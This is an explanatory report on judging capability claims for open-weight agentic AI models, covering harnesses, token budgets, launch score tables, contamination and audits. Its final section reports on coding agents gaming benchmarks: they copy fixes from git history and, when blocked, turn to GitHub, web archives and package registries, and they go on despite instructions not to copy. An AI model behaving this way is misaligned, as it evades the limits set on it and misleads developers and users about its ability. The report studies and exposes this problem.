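# Evaluating capability claims for open-weight agentic models without independent audit

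## What is an open-weight agentic model, and what would an audit of one add?

An open-weight agentic model is an AI model that anyone can download and set to work on long tasks, such as repairing software, with little human help. Companies such as China's DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish these models, usually with test scores they produced themselves. No auditor checks the scores before release. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average, so the accuracy of the scores can matter a good deal.

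### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the broader word for these learned numbers), according to the model card on the *Kimi K3* page of Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights. Users of an open-weight model have their own copy of the weights, while users of a closed model send requests to servers that the developer controls.

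Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers for the code that trained and runs the model, and for a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data description. Fuller releases exist, though, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

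An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. To book a flight, for example, an agent might search, fill in forms and pay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that the proper test is whether a reservation exists in the database at the end, regardless of what the agent reports.

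A language model on its own only produces text, so other software has to carry out its commands. This software, called a harness or, in some papers, a scaffold, gives the model tools, passes results back and controls when the model stops. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes two very different harnesses. mini-SWE-agent offers the model a single command-line tool, while Claude Code adds tools for searching and editing files, long standing instructions, and automatic shortening of the conversation when it grows too long.

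A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from public code repositories, and the usual score is the percentage that a model resolves. A token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write while attempting a task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million per run on a simulated attack against a company network.

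Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. Programmers fixed the SWE-bench Verified bugs in public years ago, so a model's training data may include the fixes, and the model may reproduce them from memory. A held-out test avoids this by keeping its tasks private. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a held-out test called PortBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

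### One bug, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is derived from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with usable tests. On average, the issue report is 195 words long, the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed 33 lines.

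To run an agent on such a task, the harness opens an isolated copy of the code from before the repair and sends the model the issue report, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a command, such as a search for a function mentioned in the report. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the harness ends the attempt because it has reached a limit.

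A grading program then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests that failed before the edit must now pass, as evidence that the bug is gone, and tests that passed before must still pass, as evidence that nothing else broke. In the notation of *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of the field, the model receives an issue description *D* and a codebase *C* and proposes an edit that turns *C* into *C′*. The task counts as resolved only if *C′* passes every test in both groups. A task has 121 tests on average, and there is no partial credit.

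Scores also depend on luck, because the same model in the same harness can solve a task once and fail it the next time. If it succeeds on 75% of attempts, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding all three times. Anthropic calls these measures pass@3 and pass^3, and either could be listed in a table as the model's score.

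The choice of harness can matter as much. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models through the same four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. Kimi K3 solved 7 tasks (11%) in a harness called OpenHands and 18 (29%) in one called openJiuwen. On one task, Kimi K3 completed its design under OpenHands and then sent the same malformed edit command four times. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, so the attempt finished with no code written, though the same design passed in two other harnesses. The harness also changed how models ranked, with Claude Opus 5 beating GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but losing to it by 30 in a harness called PI.

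Liu and Han give grounds for caution about gaps of this kind. They ran seven models through three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same harness. On the other, larger part of the benchmark, most differences between harnesses stayed within 5 points. The exceptions involved the harness OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

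Li and colleagues score each task on a single run, so some of their spread is probably noise. But noise is a poor explanation for Kimi K3's malformed edits, which account for 48 of the 55 runs that OpenHands cut short for that reason. The evidence is thinner in *When Agents Fail* (2026), where DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview and a MiniMax model swap ranks when the harness changes on SWE-bench-45, a small bug-fixing set. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task set would detect a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that harness effects are real for some models and that nobody can predict them from results on another model, which makes tables of scores harder to interpret.

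Token budget affects scores in a more consistent way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work, and that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test at one tight budget can therefore understate what a model can do. CAISI measured a score of 75.3% for GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task that counted output in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and budget. The 75.3% applies to GLM-5.2 in one simple harness at one budget, so a different figure from Z.ai or anyone else doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake.

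### Four levels of checking

The amount of outside scrutiny behind a score varies from none to a full audit.

| Level | Who chooses the test | Access needed | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own score | The developer | Full access, which only the developer has | What the developer reports having measured, in a set-up of its own choosing |
| Outsider's rerun of a public benchmark | The outsider, from tests the developer could also see | The model, the tasks and the developer's settings | Whether someone else gets the same number |
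| Outsider's held-out test | The outsider | The model only | Whether the ability extends to tasks absent from the training data |
| Audit | The auditor, guided by a stated standard | The model plus non-public records and staff | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet the standard |

GLM-5.2 has undergone everything in the table except an audit. In its release announcement on June 16, 2026, Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at similar token use. Readers of the announcement had only the company's own claim to rely on.

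CAISI then reran two public tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), to check that its own installation worked properly. It reproduced Z.ai's results, which is also decent evidence that Z.ai reported those two numbers honestly. The match does not show why the model answered correctly, since a model that had seen the questions in training would do equally well whoever ran the tests.

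PortBench ruled out that explanation for one kind of programming, translating programs between languages. GLM-5.2's programs passed 41.7% of the hidden test cases, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than either model in Z.ai's comparison. This doesn't refute Z.ai's claim, which was about standard coding benchmarks, because translation is a narrower skill. Readers must also trust CAISI here, because they can't inspect a private test either.

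All of this is evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. The paper defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes do both, against relevant standards, using deep access to information that the developer does not publish. CAISI's report draws on its own tests and Z.ai's published results, so however careful it is, it is an independent evaluation rather than an audit.

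Brundage and colleagues sort audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lightest lasts a few weeks and relies largely on the company's written statements about training. A moderate one lasts months and lets the auditor check claims about scores. The auditor sees samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and parts of the training data, interviews staff, and repeats some of the developer's internal evaluations to find out whether they ran as described. More demanding audits would aim to rule out deliberate deception, but the researchers did not consider them feasible yet in January 2026.

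For a model like GLM-5.2, a moderate audit could settle questions that no outside test can. It could show whether the training data contained benchmark answers, how many runs were behind each published number, and which results the company left out. It could also show what the company knew about the model's dangerous abilities when it decided to publish.

Such audits have hardly begun for any kind of model. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist as of December 2025, though they list some early steps, such as an outside review of the safety work behind gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Even a clean audit would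 not be a guarantee. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite their collapses as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for income.

### What publishing the weights changes

The same authors wrote their scheme for closed models and say that only part of it carries over to open weights. One reason is that much of it deals with getting access, which is often easy once the weights are public. Most outside evaluators of closed models can only send in questions and see answers, as ordinary users do. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers under its own control, without using Z.ai's interface. Anyone else with the hardware can do the same, and can study the model's internal computations as well as its answers. The hardware requirements can be large, since Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

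Running the weights privately has two further advantages for a tester. Held-out tasks stay private because no prompt passes through the developer's servers, and the model being tested stays the same. The developer of a closed model can alter it or its filters at any time, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. A capability result for downloaded weights still applies to those weights years later, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

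Open weights make a model much easier to evaluate, but its developer remains about as hard to audit as before, because the file contains no readable record of how the model was trained. Nobody can recover a list of training documents from 2.8 trillion numbers, and most developers withhold the data description that OSI asks for, so outsiders can usually only infer contamination from patterns in the scores. The company also keeps the records of its failed training runs, unreported results and internal safety tests.

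An audit meant to inform the decision to release an open-weight model also has to come before release, because the developer can't recall the copies afterward. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up those options, and users can strip out the safeguards that remain in the file. An auditor who finds a dangerous ability after the weights are published can still warn defenders. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 2026, twenty-two days after Z.ai released the weights.

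## What does a developer's own table of scores tell a reader?

In the first days after a launch, most readers have little to go on except the table of scores in the developer's announcement. Every number in it depends on the developer's choices. The developer picks the benchmarks, the version of each, and whether to run every task or a subset. It also chooses the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget. For rival models, it either runs the tests itself or copies scores that others have published.

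### Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch table

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, in a post on its Kimi website, and promised to release the weights by November 4. The model is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, and a chart in the post compares it with other models on 14 tests of coding, science and office work. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduced six of Moonshot's comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

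| Test | Subject | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | K3.1 Pro's lead over Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Extended coding | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | +5.4 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 | +2.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex agent tasks | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | −0.7 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | 3D reconstruction | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 | −3.5 |
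| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | −25.2 |

Moonshot's inclusion of the last row, Terminal-Bench Science, suggests candour, since it could have left the row out to flatter its model. That one row changes which model leads on average. Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 3.5 points across all six tests, but K3.1 Pro leads by 0.8 points when Terminal-Bench Science is excluded. Averaging percentages from unlike tests is crude, but it is roughly what readers do when they glance down a table to see which model wins.

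A launch table cannot show how many tests the developer ran and left out. Suppose two models are equally good, and luck alone decides which scores higher on each test. If the developer of one runs 20 tests, it would expect to win about ten, and could then publish only 14 of them, with ten wins and four losses. There is no evidence that Moonshot did this, but a table made this way would still include losses and look ordinary.

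Moonshot's post also reports 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0, against 55.95% for K3. The company describes this benchmark as internal, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

An outside check on the public tests came quickly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on an index of ten benchmarks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra on the same index. These scores broadly fit Moonshot's table, which also shows the three models at about the same level.

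Franzen reports that the firm measured 67% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly more than Moonshot's own 65.7%. That was the firm's highest score for any model on the test, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Moonshot had put Opus 5.5 narrowly ahead. Gaps this small can't settle which model is better, since one task is worth 1.6 points on a set of 63, the number that Li and colleagues drew from Terminal-Bench 4. The closeness of the two K3.1 Pro scores is still decent evidence that Moonshot did not inflate this row.

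Moonshot opened paid access to the model on launch day, and Artificial Analysis tested it within three days. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore overstated the problem by writing three days after the launch that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. Maier was partly right, though, because a test through the developer's servers can't confirm that the model behind them is the one the company will later publish. Outsiders could examine the weights only after Moonshot posted them on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

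Details that are easy to overlook, such as the benchmark's version, can change a score greatly. A Terminal-Bench score with no version number is close to useless. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to its model card, which the research firm SemiAnalysis reproduces, and 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 according to Artificial Analysis. The evaluators differ, so the version may not explain the whole drop. But Li and colleagues also got low scores from K3 on version 4 tasks, so most of the drop probably comes from harder tasks.

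Indexes that combine several tests have the same problem. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, but the forecasting company FutureSearch found it at 46 to 47 on November 26, probably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between.

Whether a model used tools is another such detail. 凤凰网 reports that on BenchCAD, K3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with tools and 72.8% without them, while Opus 5.5 scored 96.2% and 73.0%. Opus is slightly ahead in both conditions. But if a table compared K3.1 Pro's score with tools to Opus's score without them, K3.1 Pro would appear to lead by almost 20 points, even though both scores were genuine.

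### Where the rivals' scores come from

Franzen notes that Moonshot's comparisons combine results from its own tests with scores reported elsewhere, and that agent software and test conditions differed. So some of the 5.4-point gap between the SWE-Marathon scores of 51.7 and 46.3 may come from the software or conditions rather than the models.

Moonshot had done much the same for K3 in July. One summary on the website Tabbit describes a table that mixed results from Moonshot's harness Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the minimal mini-SWE-agent with scores from the models' own providers. Another Tabbit summary lists conditions that Moonshot disclosed in K3's technical report. For example, Moonshot ran 500 public tasks on MCP-Atlas with a limit of 100 turns and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the answers. Moonshot also warned that Anthropic's Fable 5 had a fallback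 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might set off a cybersecurity filter, either of which could affect a rival's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Such disclosure is useful even when the conditions differ. The best example in K3's model card is DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for which Moonshot reported scores in two harnesses. K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Moonshot developed Kimi Code, so a reader might suspect that it inflates K3's score, but the nearly identical mini-SWE-agent score largely removes that suspicion for this test.

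Developers of closed models build their tables the same way. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the numbers in announcements from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all released models within about a week in early September 2026. Google stated that other companies had reported their own models' scores unless it noted otherwise. Meta picked rivals' scores from its own tests, official leaderboards and the rivals' announcements. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats a run of four scores from Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), which Marie considers strong evidence of copying.

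Marie objects to unequal treatment, not to copying scores as such. A score published by a rival's own engineers can be fairer than a rerun by a competitor who doesn't know how to get the best from the model. But the new model may get the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for good settings, while its rivals appear with older scores or scores from a lower setting. A reader who sees the scores in one table will naturally assume that someone tested the models under the same conditions.

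Developers' scores for the same model can differ widely. On AutomationBench, a test of work in business software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie suggests that the companies used different versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but a reader who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus's from Anthropic would find Sol ahead by about 20 points. Scores from different tables are therefore much riskier to compare than scores from one table, and a table that copies scores from rivals' tables may carry the same risk.

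### Beam's scores came out before its weights

The American company Reflection AI announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5, 2026. For the next eleven days, only selected users on a waitlist could try it, so outsiders had much less chance to check its scores than those of K3.1 Pro, which anyone could pay to use from the first day. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) noted that Reflection was still running its final safety tests and planned to publish the results alongside the weights.

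Beam's coding scores were modest. It got 80.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind GLM-5.2 (81.0%), Kimi K3 (88.3%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6%). On DeepSWE 1.1, Beam (44.4%) and GLM-5.2 (44.0%) were almost level, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far ahead at 74.2%. Few companies would invent scores that put their model behind its competitors, so these are easier to believe than scores that put Beam first.

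Pogorelec reports that the rivals' scores came from Artificial Analysis and from DataCurve, which runs the public DeepSWE leaderboard. But K3's 88.3% is identical to the figure Moonshot published from its own harness. Artificial Analysis may have measured the same number independently, or others may have republished Moonshot's number. A reader can't tell which from the match alone, so a developer should list who ran each test as well as where it found the score.

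Reflection's main claim was about efficiency. It said that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests while using three to four times less computing power, which it estimated with the formula

compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and *T* is the average number of tokens it generates. The factor of two stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Beam has 501 billion parameters but activates only 23 billion at a time, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 460 trillion operations. A model with twice as many active parameters would need the same amount if it could finish in 5,000 tokens.

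Reflection called the result approximate, and Pogorelec points out that the formula leaves out prompt processing, the computation for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and the overhead of running a service. Leaving out prompt processing could be a serious problem for an agent, which has to read the output of every command it runs. Although the estimate is a reasonable guide to the computation needed to generate text, it is a poor guide to the total needed to finish a long task.

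The choice of rivals matters too. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that Beam compared favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Marshall (2026) observed in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that no DeepSeek model appears in Reflection's chart of scores against tokens generated. The chart covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and three American models. Antonoglou may be right, but readers cannot use the chart to check his claim.

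Reflection released the weights on October 16. FutureSearch reported that Beam then scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's index, placing 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed. This is consistent with Reflection's scorecard, which had shown Beam trailing, but it suggests that Terminal-Bench 2.1 made the models look closer in ability than they were. When the leading models score between 80% and 91%, a test has little room to separate them. The October edition of the index used the much harder version 4.0 along with nine other tests.

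### How much do benchmark papers disclose?

One might expect academic papers to report test conditions more carefully than launch posts, which are marketing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this in May 2026 in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still did not know which score to cite.

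They call their study a pilot audit, although it used only published papers and public code, without the private access that auditing a developer would involve. It covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and four that introduced older benchmarks in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs. One auditor read each paper and its code repository once and scored five fields: benchmark identity, harness, model settings, cost and a breakdown of failures. Each field got 0 for absent information, 0.5 for partial and 1 for complete. A paper's score was the unweighted average of the fields that applied to it.

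The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older kind 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its runs used, and none fully identified the software environment. The researchers wanted a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's exact contents, but several papers gave only a tag, a label the owner can later move to different contents. The SWE-bench paper scored 0.5 for identity, 0 for the harness and 0.5 for settings. It gave the number of tasks and the pass rule but no version number for the data or the grader.

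These averages are rough. The researchers planned to cover fifteen papers but ended with twelve, partly because some sources would not load, and for two of the twelve they relied on an abstract and a repository. Several scores were judgment calls. They gave SWE-bench a 0 on the harness field because the paper described a procedure without the details they were looking for, but they accept that another auditor might have marked the field as not applicable, which would have raised the paper's average. The gap between the older benchmarks and the agent papers may also exaggerate the difference in care, since the agent papers did worst on the harness field and the older benchmarks have no harness to describe.

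The study measured disclosure, but a fully documented score can still be wrong. It looked at papers by the benchmarks' creators, so its results don't directly apply to launch tables. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that companies report costs more readily than academics do. The firmest finding is that none of the eight well-known agent papers reported the cost or included a fixed record of the environment. A second auditor might get different averages but would be unlikely to overturn that finding.

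### What a reported score should state

The checklist below starts with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five fields and adds items that the Moonshot, Reflection and closed-model tables show are necessary.

| Detail | What the developer should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name, version and version of the grader | Two scores come from different tests |
| Tasks | How many it ran, and how it chose any subset | An easier selection explains a lead |
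| Harness | Name, version, instructions, tools and a digest of the environment | The harness gets better results and the model gets the credit |
| Model settings | Reasoning level, sampling settings, date, and whether it ran the released weights | Nobody can repeat the run |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how it combined them | One success in several tries passes for reliability |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and the amounts used | Extra computing passes for extra ability |
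| Rivals | Who ran each rival, when, and under which of the conditions above | The columns describe different experiments |
| Noise | The spread of scores over repeated runs | A lucky run passes for a lead |
| Failures | Counts by cause, including refusals, timeouts and crashes | A filter or a fault passes for inability |

The most serious omissions are the benchmark version, the selection of tasks and the origin of the rivals' scores. If any of these is missing, the comparison has no clear meaning, because the reader can't tell whether the models were given the same test. Omitting the harness or the number of attempts is almost as serious, at least for gaps of the size that usually separate leading models. A missing breakdown of failures is less serious, because the score is still valid and the reader only knows less about the reasons for it.

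Token use deserves more attention than it usually gets, especially from readers choosing a model for daily work. A reader who only wants to know what a model can do at its best may not mind a large budget. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, at an average cost of $2.11 per task. The median for comparable models was 87 million tokens. Price per token alone can mislead. In Marshall's made-up example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug costs 3 cents per fix, while a model at twice the price that needs only 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents.

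Even a complete entry shows only that the model reached a certain score under the stated conditions, assuming the developer reported it honestly. For Moonshot's SWE-Marathon row, that means K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 in Moonshot's set-up. To conclude that it is better than Opus 5.5 at long coding jobs, a reader would also need to know who ran Opus, in which harness and with what budget, and whether the 5.4-point lead is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same model. K3.1 Pro's 25-point deficit on Terminal-Bench Science is much too large to be ordinary noise. A poorly suited harness might explain part of it, but Moonshot had a strong incentive to find a better one before publishing.

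## How can a score rise without the ability it stands for?

A developer can report a score honestly and disclose every test condition, and the score can still overstate the model's ability. The model may have been trained on the answers or on tasks very similar to those in the test. It may find the answers during the test, or a faulty grader may accept wrong work. If the developer ran the test several times, the published score may be the one that was highest by chance. Researchers have documented all of these problems, mostly in coding benchmarks, in both closed and open-weight models.

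### Answers in the training data

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created the 500-task set in 2024 by working with engineers to filter 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

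GPT-5.2 had raised suspicion by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue report doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework with the bug, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, and the best score had risen 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could in principle account for a gain of that size.

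To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out details of the task. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each model revealed, and a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, returned the fix with the exact line numbers.

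This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks' fixes each model had memorized, and a model that had memorized a fix might have been able to solve the task without it.

Anyone with a model's weights can repeat this test, since OpenAI's probe used only prompts and answers. With the weights, a tester can also run a finer test by comparing the probability the model assigns to each token of the original fix with the probability of an equally good fix in different words. A strong preference for the original wording suggests memorisation. Neither test can show that a model didn't benefit from seeing the fixes in training, because it may have learned something useful from a fix that it can't recite. To rule that out, the tester needs a held-out test or tasks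 newer than the training data.

### Practice on tasks like the test

A developer can keep every benchmark task out of the training data and still train for the benchmark. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a way to generate large numbers of training tasks in the same form as SWE-bench. Software creates bugs in code from GitHub repositories, and a language model writes an issue report for each bug. This method produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. Training the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 32B on 5,016 worked examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points, to 40.2%.

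Much of that gain is probably real. A model that starts below 7% may hardly be able to use the tools, and learning to use them is a gain in ability. But this kind of practice can also teach habits that help only in tasks structured the same way, or only in one harness.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses. Agentica had made one of the models, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), by training Qwen3-32B further inside one of the harnesses, R2E-Gym. In that harness, DeepSWE-Preview averaged 34.4%, about the same as Mistral's Devstral-2 at 34.9%. The researchers had written the other harness, nano-agent, themselves, so they could be sure that no model had trained in it. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-Preview averaged 31.4%.

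The two models look equally good from the R2E-Gym results alone, although Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks in the neutral harness. R2E-Gym may simply suit Devstral-2 badly, though. DeepSWE-Preview lost only 3 points outside its training harness, so most of what it learned seems to have carried over.

DeepSWE-Preview's gain was much more sensitive to temperature, a sampling setting. At the recommended settings, Agentica's training had raised Qwen3-32B's score in R2E-Gym from 23.9% to 34.4%. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DeepSWE-Preview scored 19.2% and the original Qwen3-32B scored 22.3%.

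An outsider can test for narrow training by changing the form of the task while keeping the skill much the same, for instance by using an unfamiliar harness or another programming language. If the developer built on someone else's open-weight model, as Agentica did, the outsider can also run the original model to see which abilities the extra training improved. If only one benchmark score rose, that would suggest training for the test. The evidence will often be ambiguous, though, because the developer may have set out to build a model that is good only at fixing Python bugs.

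### Answers left in the test environment

An agent can raise its score by looking up answers during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data, since it can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed.

IQuestLab first reported that its open-weight model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. aicybr's technical review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, explains that IQuestLab had used outdated test images (stored copies of the software environment). Each contained the project's git history, the record of every change to the code, including changes made after the bug report. The agent could therefore read the repair it was supposed to write. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way. IQuestLab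 reran the test in the official environment, and its model page, *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, now lists 76.2%.

A quarter of 81.4 points is about 20 points, yet the correction lowered the score by only 5.2. Chance differences between the two runs may account for a point or two, but the model could evidently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had copied. Counting the copied answers would therefore greatly overstate the score's inflation, which can be measured correctly only by a rerun with the answers removed.

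The coding company Poolside caught the same fault before it published anything, as Adams, Patankar and Martin recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. During a training run, the score of its model Laguna M.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose 20% over a weekend. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model first on the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, so the team suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The agent had been searching the git history for the answer.

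After the later history was removed, agents tried to copy the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agents looked in web archives and package registries (sites programmers install software from). Cutting off all internet access would have stopped this, but many tasks need it to download files. Poolside also added an instruction not to copy solutions, which reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

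The most informative measurements come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares the same models in an open environment and in a sealed one with no git history and almost no internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, sealing the environment lowered Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, show how these drops can affect a ranking.

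| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 ranks second of these four in the open environment and last in the sealed one. Cursor promotes a private benchmark, so it has an interest in criticising public ones, but it is unlikely to have invented a result that puts its own model last.

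An AI system that reviewed the transcripts judged that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Those successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points. As with IQuest-Coder, only about one in four of the copied answers seems to have been beyond the model's own ability.

The sealed scores aren't exact measures of ability either. Sealing also blocks legitimate research, which could make a score too low. A score could also be too high, because Cursor left some package registries open so that agents could install software, and one of Poolside's agents had tried to download a project's source code from that kind of registry.

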